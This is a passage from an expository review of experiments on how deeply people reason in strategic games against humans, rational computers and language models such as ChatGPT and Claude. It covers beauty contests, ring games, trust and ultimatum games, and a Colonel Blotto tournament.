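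Subjects solved 99 percent of the one-step puzzles, 75 percent of those with two steps, 44 percent with three and 40 percent with four. Bayer and Renou report that subjects reasoned through two to three steps on average. Adding the four shares gives an average of about 2.6 steps, assuming that people who can solve a longer puzzle can also solve the shorter ones.

Performance drops sharply from two steps to three, but only slightly from three to four. People who solved the three-step puzzles also tended to solve the four-step ones (the correlation is 0.64, compared with 0.42 between two and three steps). Bayer and Renou suggest that anyone who manages three steps has probably understood the general principle, so a fourth adds little difficulty.

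Subjects might have doubted that the computers were perfectly rational despite the instructions, and Bayer and Renou found a way to check. When the player's own hat is white, the computers with red hats name their colour before she has to name hers, so she sees proof that they have followed the logic. When her hat is red, the computers keep answering that they can't know, and she has to trust that they are following it. If doubt were a problem, people would do worse with red hats, but the subjects who played a single puzzle did not.

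Bayer and Renou compare their results with an earlier experiment by Bayer and Chan, who ran the puzzle with three human players. Bayer and Chan also tested revised rules, because under the original rules a player who knew her colour lost nothing by waiting another round to name it. The figures for computer partners are estimates from a statistical model, so they differ slightly from the shares above.

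| Steps needed | Computer partners | Human partners, original rules | Human partners, revised rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 86.7% | 91.7% |
| 2 | 81.3% | 10.6% | 39.7% |
| 3 | 43.9% | 5.3% | 19.1% |

At two and three steps of reasoning, people did at least twice as well with computers as with other people. Bayer and Renou think much of the failure in the human games came from players' doubts about each other. This is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in other ways, including group size, and Bayer and Renou themselves call such comparisons difficult.

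Practice also mattered a lot. People who played only one puzzle were 25 to 30 percentage points less likely to solve it than people who met it in a series of gradually harder puzzles with feedback. When subjects repeated a puzzle, their chance of success rose by 9 to 15 points. They improved even without feedback, mostly when a puzzle had ended right after they said "I can't possibly know", which hinted that they could have known. So the cognitive bound in this experiment depended partly on experience, and an hour in the laboratory was enough to raise it.

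### The same people against computers and people

Chen and colleagues had the same people play the same games against human and computer opponents, so they didn't have to compare results from different experiments. Their subjects were students at National Taiwan University, and the analysis covers 293 of them. The researchers also used two quite different families of games, so they could test whether a person's depth of reasoning carries over from one to the other.

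The ring games resemble those of Friedenberg and Kneeland, but with the players numbered in reverse. Player 4 has the dominant option and needs one step of reasoning, while Player 1 needs four. Everyone played all four roles in two games. The games differed only in the order of Player 4's payoffs, but this changed the right choice in every role. A student who chose correctly as Players 4 and 3 but not as Player 2 counts as a two-step reasoner.

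In the guessing games, two players pick whole numbers from 1 to 100, and each earns more the closer she gets to a fraction (one third, one half or two thirds) of the other's number. Each player has her own target, so a low number doesn't automatically win as it would in the two-player beauty contest. Chen and colleagues measured depth by how many steps of elimination a player's choices were consistent with. When the fraction is one half, a player who names a number above 50 has taken no steps. Further steps reduce the highest number a player can name to 25, 13 and then 7, and in equilibrium both players name 1. A student's level is the lowest she showed in the three guessing games, which makes it hard to reach a high level by luck.

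In the computer condition, Chen and colleagues told students that the computers try to earn as much as possible, believe every participant does the same, and believe every participant believes this about the computers. A player who follows all of this and adds a step of her own reaches four steps, the most that can be detected in the ring games. The instructions did not disclose the computers' choices or explain what an equilibrium is, because the researchers worried that either would teach people the answer.

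In the human condition, students played against choices that others had already made against the computers. Their decisions couldn't affect anyone else's earnings, so generosity can't explain a difference between the two conditions. Because these opponents had been facing rational computers, they probably reasoned more deeply than people usually do against each other. If students took this into account, the difference would have been smaller. About half of the students played against the computers first, and nobody learned any results until the end.

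The table shows the share of students at each depth, worked out from the counts that Chen and colleagues report.

| Steps shown | Ring games, against computers | Ring games, against people | Guessing games, against computers | Guessing games, against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2% | 15% | 13% |
| 1 | 41% | 50% | 38% | 48% |
| 2 | 25% | 27% | 11% | 19% |
| 3 | 9% | 6% | 6% | 4% |
| 4 or more | 25% | 15% | 30% | 16% |

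Students reasoned more deeply against computers in both families of games. In the guessing games, the share of students who named the equilibrium number, 1, was 13 to 16 percentage points higher against computers. Guesses among students who named other numbers did not differ significantly between the conditions.

Of the 74 students who took all four steps against computers in the ring games, only 29 did so against people, and 19 took just one step. Of the 88 who reached the top level against computers in the guessing games, half reached it against people. So some students can work out the whole game but use fewer steps when they doubt that their opponents will work it out too.

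For most students, though, the opponent made little or no difference. In the ring games, 48 percent showed the same depth in both conditions, 35 percent went deeper against computers and 17 percent went deeper against people. The 17 percent is hard to explain except as noise, which suggests that some of the 35 percent is noise too. About two thirds of the students showed no more than two steps against the computers, in either family of games. They had been told the computers were perfectly rational, so doubts about the opponent can't explain this, and they had most likely reached their own limit.

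Other methods lead to a similar conclusion. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Bosch-Rosa and Meissner removed the opponent. Each subject chose both numbers in a two-person guessing game and received both players' earnings, so no subject had to doubt another player's reasoning. 69 percent still failed to choose the equilibrium. Jin used ring games in which players moved in turn and found that ability limited about half of the players who showed two or three steps of reasoning.

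One weakness of the comparison is that the description of the computers takes the reader through several layers of belief, which may have taught some students to reason in layers and may have confused others. To separate the effect of the description from the effect of the opponent, an experimenter would have to give people the same text and then have them play against humans. Chen and colleagues propose this test but did not run it.

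### What people do at their limit

A player who can't predict her opponent may look for the option with the best worst-case payoff, called the maximin choice. In the ring games, every role except Player 4's has one such option, and Chen and colleagues arranged the payoffs so that it was never the equilibrium choice. As Player 1, the role that needs the most steps of reasoning, 38 percent of students picked the maximin option in both games against computers, and 44 percent did so against people.

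The pattern reversed among students who had stopped at two steps. In the roles that were too hard for them, 43 percent consistently chose the maximin option against computers, compared with 24 percent against people. Chen and colleagues interpret this as caution towards the computers. But the maximin option is also the best reply to an opponent who picks at random, so some of these students may have treated the computer as unpredictable without considering the worst case.

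### Is depth stable once beliefs are fixed?

Georganas and colleagues found that a person's level of reasoning in one family of games did not predict their level in another well. But the subjects played against other people, so their levels could have varied because their beliefs about their opponents did. Chen and colleagues argue that playing against an opponent known to be rational fixes those beliefs and reveals a stable ability.

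The same depth of reasoning appeared in the ring games and the guessing games for 38.2 percent of the students against computers and 41.3 percent against people. These shares need to be compared with the matches expected by chance, because two unrelated measures will often agree if most people reason one step deep in both. Chen and colleagues put the chance rate at 32.8 percent for computers and 40.3 percent for people. Consistency therefore exceeded chance by about 5 points against computers (p = 0.058) and by only 1 point against people (p = 0.768).

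These chance rates look too high. They match the rates from drawing both of a student's levels from the distribution of the lower of her two levels. If each level is instead drawn from the distribution for its own family of games, as in the table above, the chance rates are about 26 percent against computers and 32 percent against people. Students then exceed chance by about 12 points against computers and 9 against people. This suggests that depth carries over somewhat whoever the opponent is, and that fixing beliefs helps only a little.

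The ranking of students supports the same reading. Chen and colleagues checked whether, in pairs of students, the one who reasoned further in the ring games also did so in the guessing games. The ratio of pairs whose order reversed to pairs whose order held was 0.30 against computers and 0.37 against people. It would be about 1 if students' levels in the two types of game were unrelated. The difference is larger when the comparison uses only the condition each student played first, with ratios of 0.32 against computers and 0.53 against people.

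Some levels were also more stable across games than others. Of the 74 students who took four steps against computers in the ring games, 52 also reached the top level in the guessing games. But most of the students who took two steps in the ring games dropped to one or none, and none of the 25 who took three stayed at three. Chen and colleagues therefore tried a simpler scheme with three types of people: those who choose at random, those who avoid clearly bad options and those who play the equilibrium. When they predicted students' guesses from their behaviour in the ring games, the simpler scheme had errors 30 to 60 percent smaller than the one based on steps.

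This fits well with the red-hat puzzle, where people who could manage three steps could usually manage four. In both experiments, the main divide is between people who reason through the whole game and those who don't. An apparent depth of two or three may often mean only that a person avoided some bad choices.

Chen and colleagues also gave the students short tests, including three questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. Against computers, each correct answer to these questions was associated with 0.30 more steps of reasoning in the ring games and 0.57 more in the guessing games. The figures against people were about a fifth lower, as one would expect if choices there also reflect beliefs about the opponent. Students who planned ahead in a separate decision task also reasoned further, but short-term memory did not predict depth. Even against computers, the tests together explain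 only 10 to 18 percent of the variation in depth.

### Knowing that a machine is rational

These experiments give a rough idea of how much of people's shallow play comes from their beliefs about their opponents. In Chen and colleagues' games, facing a computer known to be rational instead of a person raised the share of students at the top level by 11 to 14 percentage points. But 70 to 75 percent fell short of that level even against the computers, and the main obstacle for them seems to have been the reasoning itself.

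A person can rate a machine very highly and still play as if it reasoned only one or two steps. Johnson and colleagues' subjects knew how their computers would bargain, yet they offered them $1.84 before a lesson in backward induction and 62 cents less after it. The computers were equally rational both times, but before the lesson the subjects had no way to work out what a rational opponent would accept. Their higher first offer therefore did not mean that they underrated the computers.

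These experiments are of limited use for Clifton's question about highly intelligent computers, because the subjects did not have to judge how the machine reasoned. The experimenter had told them, and they had good reason to believe her. Someone negotiating with a commercial AI system has to estimate for herself how far it thinks ahead, and she may guess too high or too low.

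## Do people think as hard about a machine as about a person?

People who learn that their opponent is a machine may change their estimate of how far ahead it thinks. They may also put more or less effort into the problem, or care less about how their opponent fares. Any of these can change their choices, so an experimenter who sees people choose differently against machines can't tell from the choices alone which of these changed.

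### Depth, effort and motive

Alaoui and Penta's model helps to separate depth from effort. In it, a player stops reasoning when the next step would take more effort than it is worth to her. If she enjoys outwitting a person more than outwitting a program, each step is worth more to her against the person, and she may take a step that she would skip against the program. She could then play more deeply against the person even if she thought that both opponents could outreason her.

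A player's motives are easiest to mistake for depth of reasoning in games where the selfish choice is also the far-sighted one. Suppose Ann can end a game immediately, which gives her $4 and Bob $1, or let Bob decide. Bob can then take $8 and leave Ann $2, or split the money so that each gets $5. If Ann thinks ahead and expects Bob to be selfish, she ends the game, because letting him decide would leave her with $2. If she lets Bob decide, an observer might conclude that she hadn't thought about what he would do.

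But Ann may have thought about it and not minded. If a dollar for Bob is worth 30 cents to her, ending the game is worth 4 + 0.3 × 1 = $4.30 and letting Bob decide is worth 2 + 0.3 × 8 = $4.40. She lets him decide even though she expects him to take the $8. If she plays a computer instead, and its winnings go to nobody, she ends the game. The observer then credits her with an extra step of reasoning, although she reasoned the same way both times.

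An experimenter needs a different safeguard for each of these possibilities:

| What may change | Effect on play against a machine | How to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Depth attributed to the counterpart | The player expects more or fewer steps and responds to that | Give her the same information about how a human and a machine counterpart reason |
| Effort | She works through more or fewer steps, whatever she expects | Add a task where effort pays but the counterpart's reasoning doesn't matter |
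| Motive | She cares less about the counterpart's earnings or about fairness | Make sure that her choices can't affect anyone else's earnings |

The counterpart also has to behave the same way under both descriptions, because players in a repeated game respond to what they see. Some researchers achieve this by only pretending that there is a machine. Collins, who writes about behavioural science, reports that studies of how people interact with computers often deceive their participants, and often use material that the researchers prepared by hand instead of any AI. This keeps the counterpart's behaviour constant, but the comparison is worth little if participants realise they are being deceived.

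### The same programs as people and as slot machines

In *The Social Bayesian Brain*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) analysed data from 26 young adults in Paris who played against the same computer programs in both halves of an experiment. In one half, they thought they were playing hide and seek against other people. In the other, they thought they were gambling on slot machines.

In hide and seek, the participant was always the seeker. She had 1.3 seconds to look behind a wall or a tree, and she won the round if the hider was there; otherwise the hider won. In the casino version, she chose between two slot machines, knowing that exactly one would pay out. In both versions, she saw the correct answer after every round. Each version had four sessions of 60 rounds, each session against a different program.

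The laboratory did not allow deceptive instructions, so Devaine and colleagues never told participants that they were playing each other. They brought a group into the same room, announced that everyone would "play hide and seek against four different players", and explained the roles of hider and seeker. Every participant then learned from her own screen that she was a seeker. Nobody voiced any suspicion afterwards.

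One of the four programs ignored the player and chose at random, with a 65 percent preference for one side. The other three learned from her choices and differed in how deeply they modelled her. Devaine and colleagues call them 0-ToM, 1-ToM and 2-ToM, after "theory of mind", the psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others. (Psychologists also call this mentalizing.)

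### How the programs model the player

All three learning programs turn a prediction into a choice in the same way. Let p be the program's estimate of the probability that the seeker will look behind the wall. If the program hides behind the wall, it wins with probability 1 − p, and if it hides behind the tree, it wins with probability p. The advantage of the wall is the difference, 1 − 2p. The program then chooses the wall with probability

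P(wall) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(1 − 2p)/β))

where β sets how often the program departs from its best option. Suppose p is 0.7 and β is 0.2. The wall has an advantage of −0.4, and the program hides there only 12 percent of the time. A larger β would bring this closer to 50 percent.

The programs differ in how they arrive at p. The 0-ToM program assumes that the seeker has some tendency to look behind the wall and that this tendency can drift over time, but it does not model her beliefs. After each round, it adjusts its estimate of the tendency in proportion to how far off its prediction was. The faster the drift it assumes, the more weight it gives to her latest choices. If it assumes no drift, it simply counts how often she has looked in each place.

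The 1-ToM program treats the seeker as a 0-ToM learner, who tracks where the hider has been. If the program has hidden behind the wall several times in a row, it calculates that such a learner would expect it there again and look there, so it moves to the tree. It estimates from the seeker's choices how quickly she learns and how consistently she acts on her predictions.

The 2-ToM program keeps a running probability for each kind of seeker. Suppose both start out equally likely, and a 0-ToM seeker would look behind the wall with probability 0.8 and a 1-ToM seeker with probability 0.4. If the player looks behind the wall, the probability that she is a 0-ToM seeker rises from one half to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or two thirds. The program also updates its estimates of how each kind of seeker learns at the same time.

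This resembles the cognitive hierarchy model, since each program that models the player's beliefs places her at some level below its own. The main difference is that these programs learn as they play, while a player in the cognitive hierarchy model makes one choice based on fixed beliefs about the population.

### What the description changed

Devaine and colleagues scored each session as the number of correct guesses minus the number of incorrect ones. Participants averaged +1.79 when they thought they were playing hide and seek against people (p = 0.008) and −1.28 when they thought they were playing slot machines in a casino (p = 0.047). The difference of about 3 points is statistically significant (p = 0.002) but small, since participants guessed correctly roughly 30.9 times out of 60 in hide and seek and 29.4 times in the casino.

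| Program | Described as a person | Described as a slot machine |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with a preferred side | Players won | Players won |
| 0-ToM | Players won | About even |
| 1-ToM | Players won | Players lost |
| 2-ToM | About even | Players lost |

The description of the opponent made the largest difference against 1-ToM (p = 0.003). This makes sense if people reasoned at about the level of 2-ToM when they thought they were facing a person and below 1-ToM when they thought it was a slot machine.

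In the casino, participants tended to repeat their own last choice and to pick whichever machine had just paid out. In hide and seek, they switched sides more and copied the hider's last move less. Devaine and colleagues fitted a range of learning models to these choices. Models in which the player attributes beliefs to her opponent fitted best for hide and seek, while models in which she doesn't fitted best for the casino. Among the models that include beliefs, 2-ToM was about twice as common as 1-ToM, and 3-ToM fitted hardly anyone.

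Participants' own accounts were similar. Most said they tried to adapt to their opponent in hide and seek but looked for patterns over time in the casino. Some noticed that the hiders were responding to their choices, but thought the slot machines followed complicated sequences fixed in advance. Participants looked for structure in both games, but in the casino they looked for the wrong kind, and 60 rounds of feedback did little to correct them.

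Results against the random program help test whether participants simply tried less hard in the casino. A player can do better against this program by paying attention to its preferred side, though not by thinking about its beliefs. Always choosing that side would give an expected 39 correct guesses and a score of +18. Participants scored well under half of that in hide and seek, so trying harder could still have helped. But they did about equally well against this program under both descriptions, and they didn't respond more slowly in the casino. Both results suggest that the description changed how people thought about the programs more than how hard they tried.

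Caring less about a machine than about a person can't explain the result either. It would, if anything, give players less reason to hold back against the slot machine in the casino, but the participants did worse there.

The design leaves other explanations open. Everyone played hide and seek first, then did two other tasks before the casino, and the whole experiment lasted about an hour and a half. Practice should have helped people in the casino, but they may also have been tired. Devaine and colleagues acknowledge this and a more serious problem, that people have ideas about how slot machines work. Someone who knows that real slot machines don't react to their users has a good reason not to look for a reaction. Warning people that the machines followed a hidden rule might have improved their play.

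The evidence that the description mattered more against more sophisticated programs is also weaker than the separate comparisons suggest. Devaine and colleagues tested for this trend across all four programs and didn't find it (p = 0.35), although with 26 participants the test could easily have missed a real trend.

This experiment also doesn't directly answer Clifton's question about highly intelligent computers, because most people don't see a slot machine as an opponent, whereas a negotiating program clearly is one. The experiment shows that people can miss strategic behaviour when they don't expect any. To learn whether the word "machine" has the same effect, an experimenter would need a third description of the same programs, such as "an AI that learns from your choices".

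### Brain activity against people and machines

Brain imaging is another way to look for a difference, and it doesn't depend on whether players win or lose. For *Neural correlates of depth of strategic reasoning in medial prefrontal cortex* (2009), Coricelli and Nagel scanned people playing the beauty contest against other people or against a computer that picked numbers at random. Those whose choices implied they expected other people to reason strategically showed more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is often active when people think about what others are thinking. Activity there also correlated with choosing numbers closer to the winning ones.

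This is good evidence that deeper reasoning about people uses brain regions involved in mentalizing, but poor evidence about machines, because the participants knew the computer chose at random. It had no thoughts for them to work out, and a person who drew numbers from a hat would have posed the same problem.

In *How do we think machines think?* (2012), Chaminade and colleagues scanned people playing rock-paper-scissors who believed their opponent was a person, a humanoid robot with artificial intelligence, or a computer that played at random. The medial prefrontal cortex and the right temporoparietal junction, both linked to mentalizing, responded only to the person. In several regions linked to attention, working memory and planning, activity was highest for the person, lower for the robot and lowest for the random computer.

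That pattern is consistent with people putting some effort into playing an intelligent machine without thinking about it as they would about a person. But a scan can't show how many steps of reasoning people use. They might cleverly predict a robot's moves from regularities in its behaviour without much activity in regions associated with mentalizing. Rock-paper-scissors is also a poor test of depth, because the equilibrium is to play all three moves at random, so a good player's choices reveal very little about how she reasons.

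The review *Social learning through prediction error in the brain* describes evidence that people learn about others partly through the same kind of error signals that they use to learn about rewards, and it cautions that social and reward learning may not be categorically distinct. If social thinking overlaps with other kinds of thinking in this way, low activity in a mentalizing region does not prove that someone has stopped reasoning about her opponent.

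Scans seem more promising for following how a person's view of her opponent changes. *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* reports that most participants adapted their strategies as their opponents became more or less sophisticated. Activity across a network of brain regions tracked these adjustments, and the researchers could use it to predict how much new participants would update their beliefs. The same method could in principle show whether people revise their beliefs about a supposed AI as readily as their beliefs about a person. The 2012 robot results are too old to settle that, since many people now converse with machines every day.

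### Knowing that a partner reasons correctly

In most experiments with rational computers, the computer not only isn't human but also never makes a mistake. If people reason better with the computer than with a human partner, either difference could be the cause. Bayer and Renou (2026), in *Interacting with Man or Machine*, set out to separate the two effects.

They designed an interactive reasoning task and paired people either with other people or with an AI that reasons correctly. They varied the difficulty by changing how many steps of counterfactual reasoning a problem required. In a counterfactual step, someone supposes something that may be false and works out what would follow. In the red-hat puzzle, for instance, Ann supposes that her own hat is white and works out what Bob would then say.

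People did much better with human partners on simple problems, but better with the AI on difficult problems, which required more reasoning.

*Interacting with Man or Machine* also reports experiments in which people played with human experts. These showed that the differences came from knowing that the AI reasons correctly, not from its being nonhuman. So when people reason further with a computer, the reason may be that they have a reliable partner, and an equally reliable person might have the same effect.

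A reliable partner is an advantage on hard problems because doubts about a partner add up as an argument gets longer. Suppose a player thinks her partner gets each step right with probability 0.9, independently of the others. An argument that relies on one of the partner's steps is then sound with probability 0.9, one that relies on three with probability 0.73, and one that relies on five with probability 0.59. At five steps, she may reasonably wonder whether the argument is worth working through. If the partner is always right, the argument holds however long it is.

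Depth and effort are closely linked in practice. Someone who doubts her partner's reasoning has less to gain from each further step of her own reasoning, so her doubts can reduce her effort as well as change her conclusions.

It is harder to explain why players did worse on simple problems when they knew their partner was reliable, since that knowledge should help or make no difference. People may leave more of the work to a partner they know to be right. Or they may suspect a catch when an expert or an AI is involved and overlook the obvious answer. Both explanations are guesses, but either would mean that trust in a partner's reasoning can replace a person's own reasoning.

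In Bayer and Renou's earlier red-hat experiment, people did somewhat better with computer partners even on one-step puzzles, which doesn't fit the result for simple problems. But the experiment's figures for human partners came from a separate experiment, so it is the weaker evidence of the two. On harder problems, the results of the two studies match.

In ordinary life, nobody guarantees that an AI system reasons correctly. A user who has seen a chatbot make silly mistakes may trust its logic less than a competent colleague's. If reliability is what matters, she will probably reason less well with the chatbot than with the colleague on hard problems, even though the chatbot is a machine.

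### When selfishness looks like depth

Economists have long known that people treat computers less generously than they treat each other. *Strategic interactions between humans and artificial intelligence* (March, 2021) reviews many experiments with computer players and finds that people often behave more selfishly and more rationally when computers are involved. These two effects are hard to separate because game theorists usually work out the rational choice for a player who cares only about her own payoff. Someone who stops caring about her counterpart will therefore move towards that choice without thinking any harder.

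In one type of experiment, one person proposes how to split a sum of money and another accepts or refuses. If the second person refuses, neither gets anything. Vijayakumar, Yang and DeFranza report in *Does Interacting with AI Make Us Think More Rationally?* that people who believed they were dealing with an AI accepted unfair offers they would typically have rejected from a person. The researchers describe those who accepted as acting more rationally. They also found that people strongly associate AI with logic and human decisions with emotion.

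That is true in the narrow sense that these participants earned more money. But a person responding to an offer doesn't need to predict anything, because she knows she can take $2 or nothing, whether the offer came from a person or a program. People often refuse a low offer to punish someone for being unfair, and punishing a program is less satisfying. The change in behaviour that Vijayakumar and colleagues found may therefore come from a different view of how AI makes decisions, a weaker wish to punish, or both, and it isn't evidence that people reason more deeply.

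Karpus and colleagues separated expectations from motives more directly in *Algorithm exploitation* (2021). In nine experiments, people played social dilemmas with either a person or an AI agent. In these games, both players do well if they cooperate, but at least one may be tempted to take advantage of the other. Participants expected the AI agents to be as cooperative as people, but they cooperated less with the AI and were more willing to exploit its cooperation.

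If people had cooperated less because they distrusted the AI, they should also have expected it to cooperate less. Distrust is easier to rule out in the trust game, where one player decides whether to trust the other with a larger joint sum, and the second then decides whether to share it or keep most of it. The second player already knows the first has trusted her, so she has nothing left to predict. If she keeps more when the first player is a machine, her motives must be different.

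The same thing happens over repeated play. Learning algorithms can get people to cooperate while they believe they are playing with another person, but cooperation collapses once they know they are facing a machine.

An experimenter could easily mistake indifference to a machine for strategic depth. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. If both players know the game lasts ten rounds, backward induction from the last round leads a selfish player to defect in all ten. A player who defects in every round because she doesn't care about the machine makes the same choices without working backwards.

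Motives probably don't explain all of the seemingly more rational play against computers, though. Chen and colleagues designed their experiment to rule out generosity, and their students still reasoned more deeply against rational computers than against people. Records of what people look at, like those of Johnson and colleagues, can also help separate reasoning from motives, since a player who makes a low offer to a computer without looking at the last round has probably not worked backwards from it.

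People are sometimes willing to deal with machines, and may even prefer them. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, ran three experiments with 975 participants in which people and bots based on a language model competed to be chosen as partners. As the title indicates, people can come to favour the bots. They could still exploit a bot they chose for its trustworthiness, since a partner who reliably cooperates is also the easiest to take advantage of.

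Expectations of cooperation can also affect measured depth. A player who expects her counterpart to choose a number to benefit both players faces a different problem from one who expects it to maximise its own winnings. This matters particularly for language models, because people expect both rationality and cooperation from them, as Barak and Costa-Gomes found.

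## What changes when the opponent is a language model?

A language model is an AI system trained on text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A person playing against one must judge for herself how far ahead it thinks, so experiments with language models come closer to Clifton's question than experiments with rational computers do.

Two experiments compare how the same people play a one-shot game against other people and against language models, with different results. Barak and Costa-Gomes found that people name lower numbers in the beauty contest when they play against models, as if they expected the models to reason more deeply. Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Not Yet*, found that people hardly change their play between the two kinds of opponent in a game about dividing resources. Flaws in the design of the beauty contest experiment tend to exaggerate the difference in play,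 while those in the other experiment tend to hide it.

### ChatGPT and Claude in the beauty contest

In April 2024, Barak and Costa-Gomes ran an experiment with 72 students, mostly from quantitative subjects other than economics. The students first played several beauty contests against one another, including one with three players, a fraction of two thirds and a prize of £3. They then predicted which numbers the others in their session had chosen. After that, they played the three-player contest again, with instructions that described their two opponents as "advanced language models", ChatGPT and Claude. The students didn't learn any results until the end.

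| | Against people | Against language models |
|---|---|---|
| Average number | 29 | 23 |
| Average without the zeros | 30.5 | 27.2 |
| Students who named 0 | 3 (4.2%) | 11 (15.3%) |

The differences in the average (p = 0.004) and in the share of zeros (p = 0.024) are statistically significant. But only half of the students chose a lower number against the models, by 18.2 on average. About 38 percent chose a higher one, by 7.3 on average, and the rest didn't change their number.

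Much of the gap comes from the few students who named 0. Without them, the gap shrinks from 6 points to about 3 and is only marginally significant (p = 0.060). So the experiment gives some evidence that a minority of people play very differently against language models, and much weaker evidence about everyone else.

### Practice as a rival explanation

Every student played against people first, so by the time they played the models, they had worked through a series of similar problems and thought about what others would choose. In Bayer and Renou's red-hat experiment, people got better at a puzzle by repeating it, even without feedback. Practice could therefore have lowered the numbers the students chose, whoever they were playing.

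Barak and Costa-Gomes checked for this by using differences in the order of decisions between their four sessions. The three-player contest against people came first in one session, with 18 students, and fourth or fifth in the others, after the students had had some practice. Without the session in which it came first, the gap between human and machine opponents falls to 4.1 points and is no longer significant (p = 0.153).

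These averages imply a gap of about 12 points in the omitted session, nearly three times as large as in the other sessions. We would expect a larger gap there if practice explains part of the result. The estimate is rough, though, and leaving out a quarter of the students makes any real effect harder to detect. Practice may also account for some of the remaining 4.1 points, because the students in the other sessions still did the prediction task between their two choices.

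The increase in zeros holds up slightly better. In the three remaining sessions, 3 of 54 students named 0 against people and 9 did so against the models (p = 0.066). But students might also learn to choose 0 through practice. A control group that played the contest against people twice would have shown how far numbers fall from practice alone.

The students who passed the test of strategic reasoning seem to have named 0 against the models more often than the rest, but the reported figures for this group are inconsistent. Barak and Costa-Gomes count 12 strong reasoners, yet their statistical test compares a group of 17 with a group of 55. They may have used the wrong group, since 17 is the number of students who made a choice that fit their own predictions. That is one of the three conditions for being a strong reasoner, and only 12 of the 17 also met the other two. Barak and Costa-Gomes also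 report four zeros from strong reasoners in one passage and six in another.

With either set of numbers, about a third of the stronger group named 0, compared with roughly a tenth of the others. The error probably doesn't explain this difference, but the difference depends on a handful of people. Barak and Costa-Gomes had not posted a corrected version by January 2026.

### Why the students named zero

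After the contest against the models, the students explained their choices in their own words. Of the 11 who had named 0, six referred to the models' ability to reason, expecting them to work through the steps or to know similar problems already. Another four thought the models would cooperate by naming 0 so that all three players could share the prize.

Expecting cooperation is odd here, because the players gain nothing as a group by agreeing. The prize is £3 whether one player wins it or all three split it. The three could also split it by all naming 25, but then any of them could win the whole prize by naming a slightly lower number, which is impossible when all three name 0. A student who expects the models to share the prize therefore still has to understand the game, but she doesn't have to believe that they reason more deeply than people.

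This matters for Clifton's question because a low number seems to show that a player thinks the machine reasons deeply. Only six of the 72 students, or 8 percent, named 0 and cited the models' reasoning as why. Barak and Costa-Gomes report reasons only for the students who named 0, so it isn't clear why many others lowered their numbers by less.

Other experiments suggest that people don't generally expect language models to cooperate. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes an experiment with five games in which participants expected ChatGPT to be more self-serving and less fair than a person, and so cooperated less with it.

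Communication can make a large difference too. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an AI partner. Unconditional defection accounted for 40 percent of their play when they couldn't chat with it and almost none when they could. The students in the beauty contest couldn't exchange messages with the models, so the four who counted on cooperation had no promise to rely on.

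### What was the best number to name?

With only three players, a player has to allow for the effect of her own number on the average. Suppose the other two both name x and she names y. The average is (2x + y)/3, and the target is two thirds of that. To land exactly on the target, she needs

y = (2/3) × (2x + y)/3, which gives y = 4x/7

Each step of reasoning therefore multiplies the number by 4/7 instead of 2/3. Starting from 50, the first three steps give 28.6, 16.3 and 9.3. The students' average of 29 against people is almost exactly one step, and their average of 23 against the models is about halfway between one step and two. If we take the averages at face value, the students reasoned about half a step further against the models than against people.

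Two months earlier, Barak and Costa-Gomes had given the same problem to ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, and both chose 50. ChatGPT's explanation cited the centipede game, which is a different game. Neither model took even one step of strategic reasoning, so every student who expected them to reason their way to 0 overestimated them.

The mistake cost those students nothing. When both opponents name the same positive number, any lower number wins, so every student who went below 50 won the full £3. The prize from a given choice depends on what the two models do:

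| Numbers the models name | Prize for naming 0 | Prize for naming 10 | Prize for naming 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | £3 | £3 | £3 |
| 20 and 20 | £3 | £3 | £0 |
| 0 and 50 | £1.50 | £3 | £3 |
| 0 and 0 | £1 | £0 | £0 |
| 20 and 90 | £0 | £0 | £3 |

If one model had named 0 and the other 50, a student who named 10 would have won £3, because the average would have been 20 and the target 13.3. If she had named 0, she would have tied with the first model and won £1.50. When both models name positive numbers, 0 wins if the higher number is less than 1.25 times the lower one and loses if it is more.

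A student who expects two chatbots to give the same answer has a good reason to name 0, however deeply she thinks they reason. For her, the three-player contest works like the two-player one. The strong reasoners had all named 0 in at least one two-player contest, so they were well placed to notice this.

None of the reasons that Barak and Costa-Gomes describe includes this full argument, although one student expected the models to cooperate at least with each other. The experiment can't settle the matter, because the students predicted their fellow students' choices but not the models'. A contest against one language model and one person would weaken the incentive to treat the opponents as a pair.

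### Three tournaments with campaign trips

Dagaev and colleagues used a game in which there is no number, like 0, that a perfect reasoner would choose. Each player is a candidate for president of a fictional country with nine states and divides up to 100 campaign trips among them without seeing the opponent's plan. The candidate who visits a state more often wins its votes, a tie splits them, and the candidate with more votes wins the match. Game theorists call this a Colonel Blotto game and usually describe it in terms of troops and battlefields.

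Every plan loses to some other plan, so no single plan can be the equilibrium. Players in equilibrium have to randomise, as in the 11–20 game. But here they choose from an enormous number of plans, and a player needs a rough idea of what sorts of plan the others will submit.

Dagaev and colleagues measured depth by counting the states that received more than 11 trips. They chose this threshold because an equal split, which counts as level 0, gives 11 trips to eight states and 12 to the ninth. A level 1 player expects many equal splits, so she gives up one state and makes 12 trips to each of the other eight. A level 2 player gives up another state and makes 14 trips to each of the remaining seven, which beats level 1 in seven of the nine states.

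This continues up to level 4, with 19 or 20 trips to each of five states. One more step would leave her with four strong states, and she would lose the match unless she picked up votes in the states she had given up. Dagaev and colleagues therefore put all plans with four or fewer strong states (except the level-0 plans) into a separate category, level 5+.

Dagaev and colleagues ran three tournaments in the autumn of 2025. In the first, people played only against people. In the second, the researchers added one plan from each of several models, apparently 23 in all, judging by the published percentages. In the third, as many plans came from models as from people. Every plan played every other plan once. The table shows the levels of the human plans, which numbered 205 in the first tournament and 207 in each of the others.

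| Level | States with more than 11 trips | People only | A few models added | As many models as people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.4% | 5.8% | 6.8% |
| 1 | 8 | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 7 | 5.4% | 3.4% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 6 | 11.2% | 11.1% | 9.2% |
| 4 | 5 | 54.6% | 50.2% | 48.3% |
| 5+ | 2 to 4 | 21.5% | 27.0% | 26.5% |

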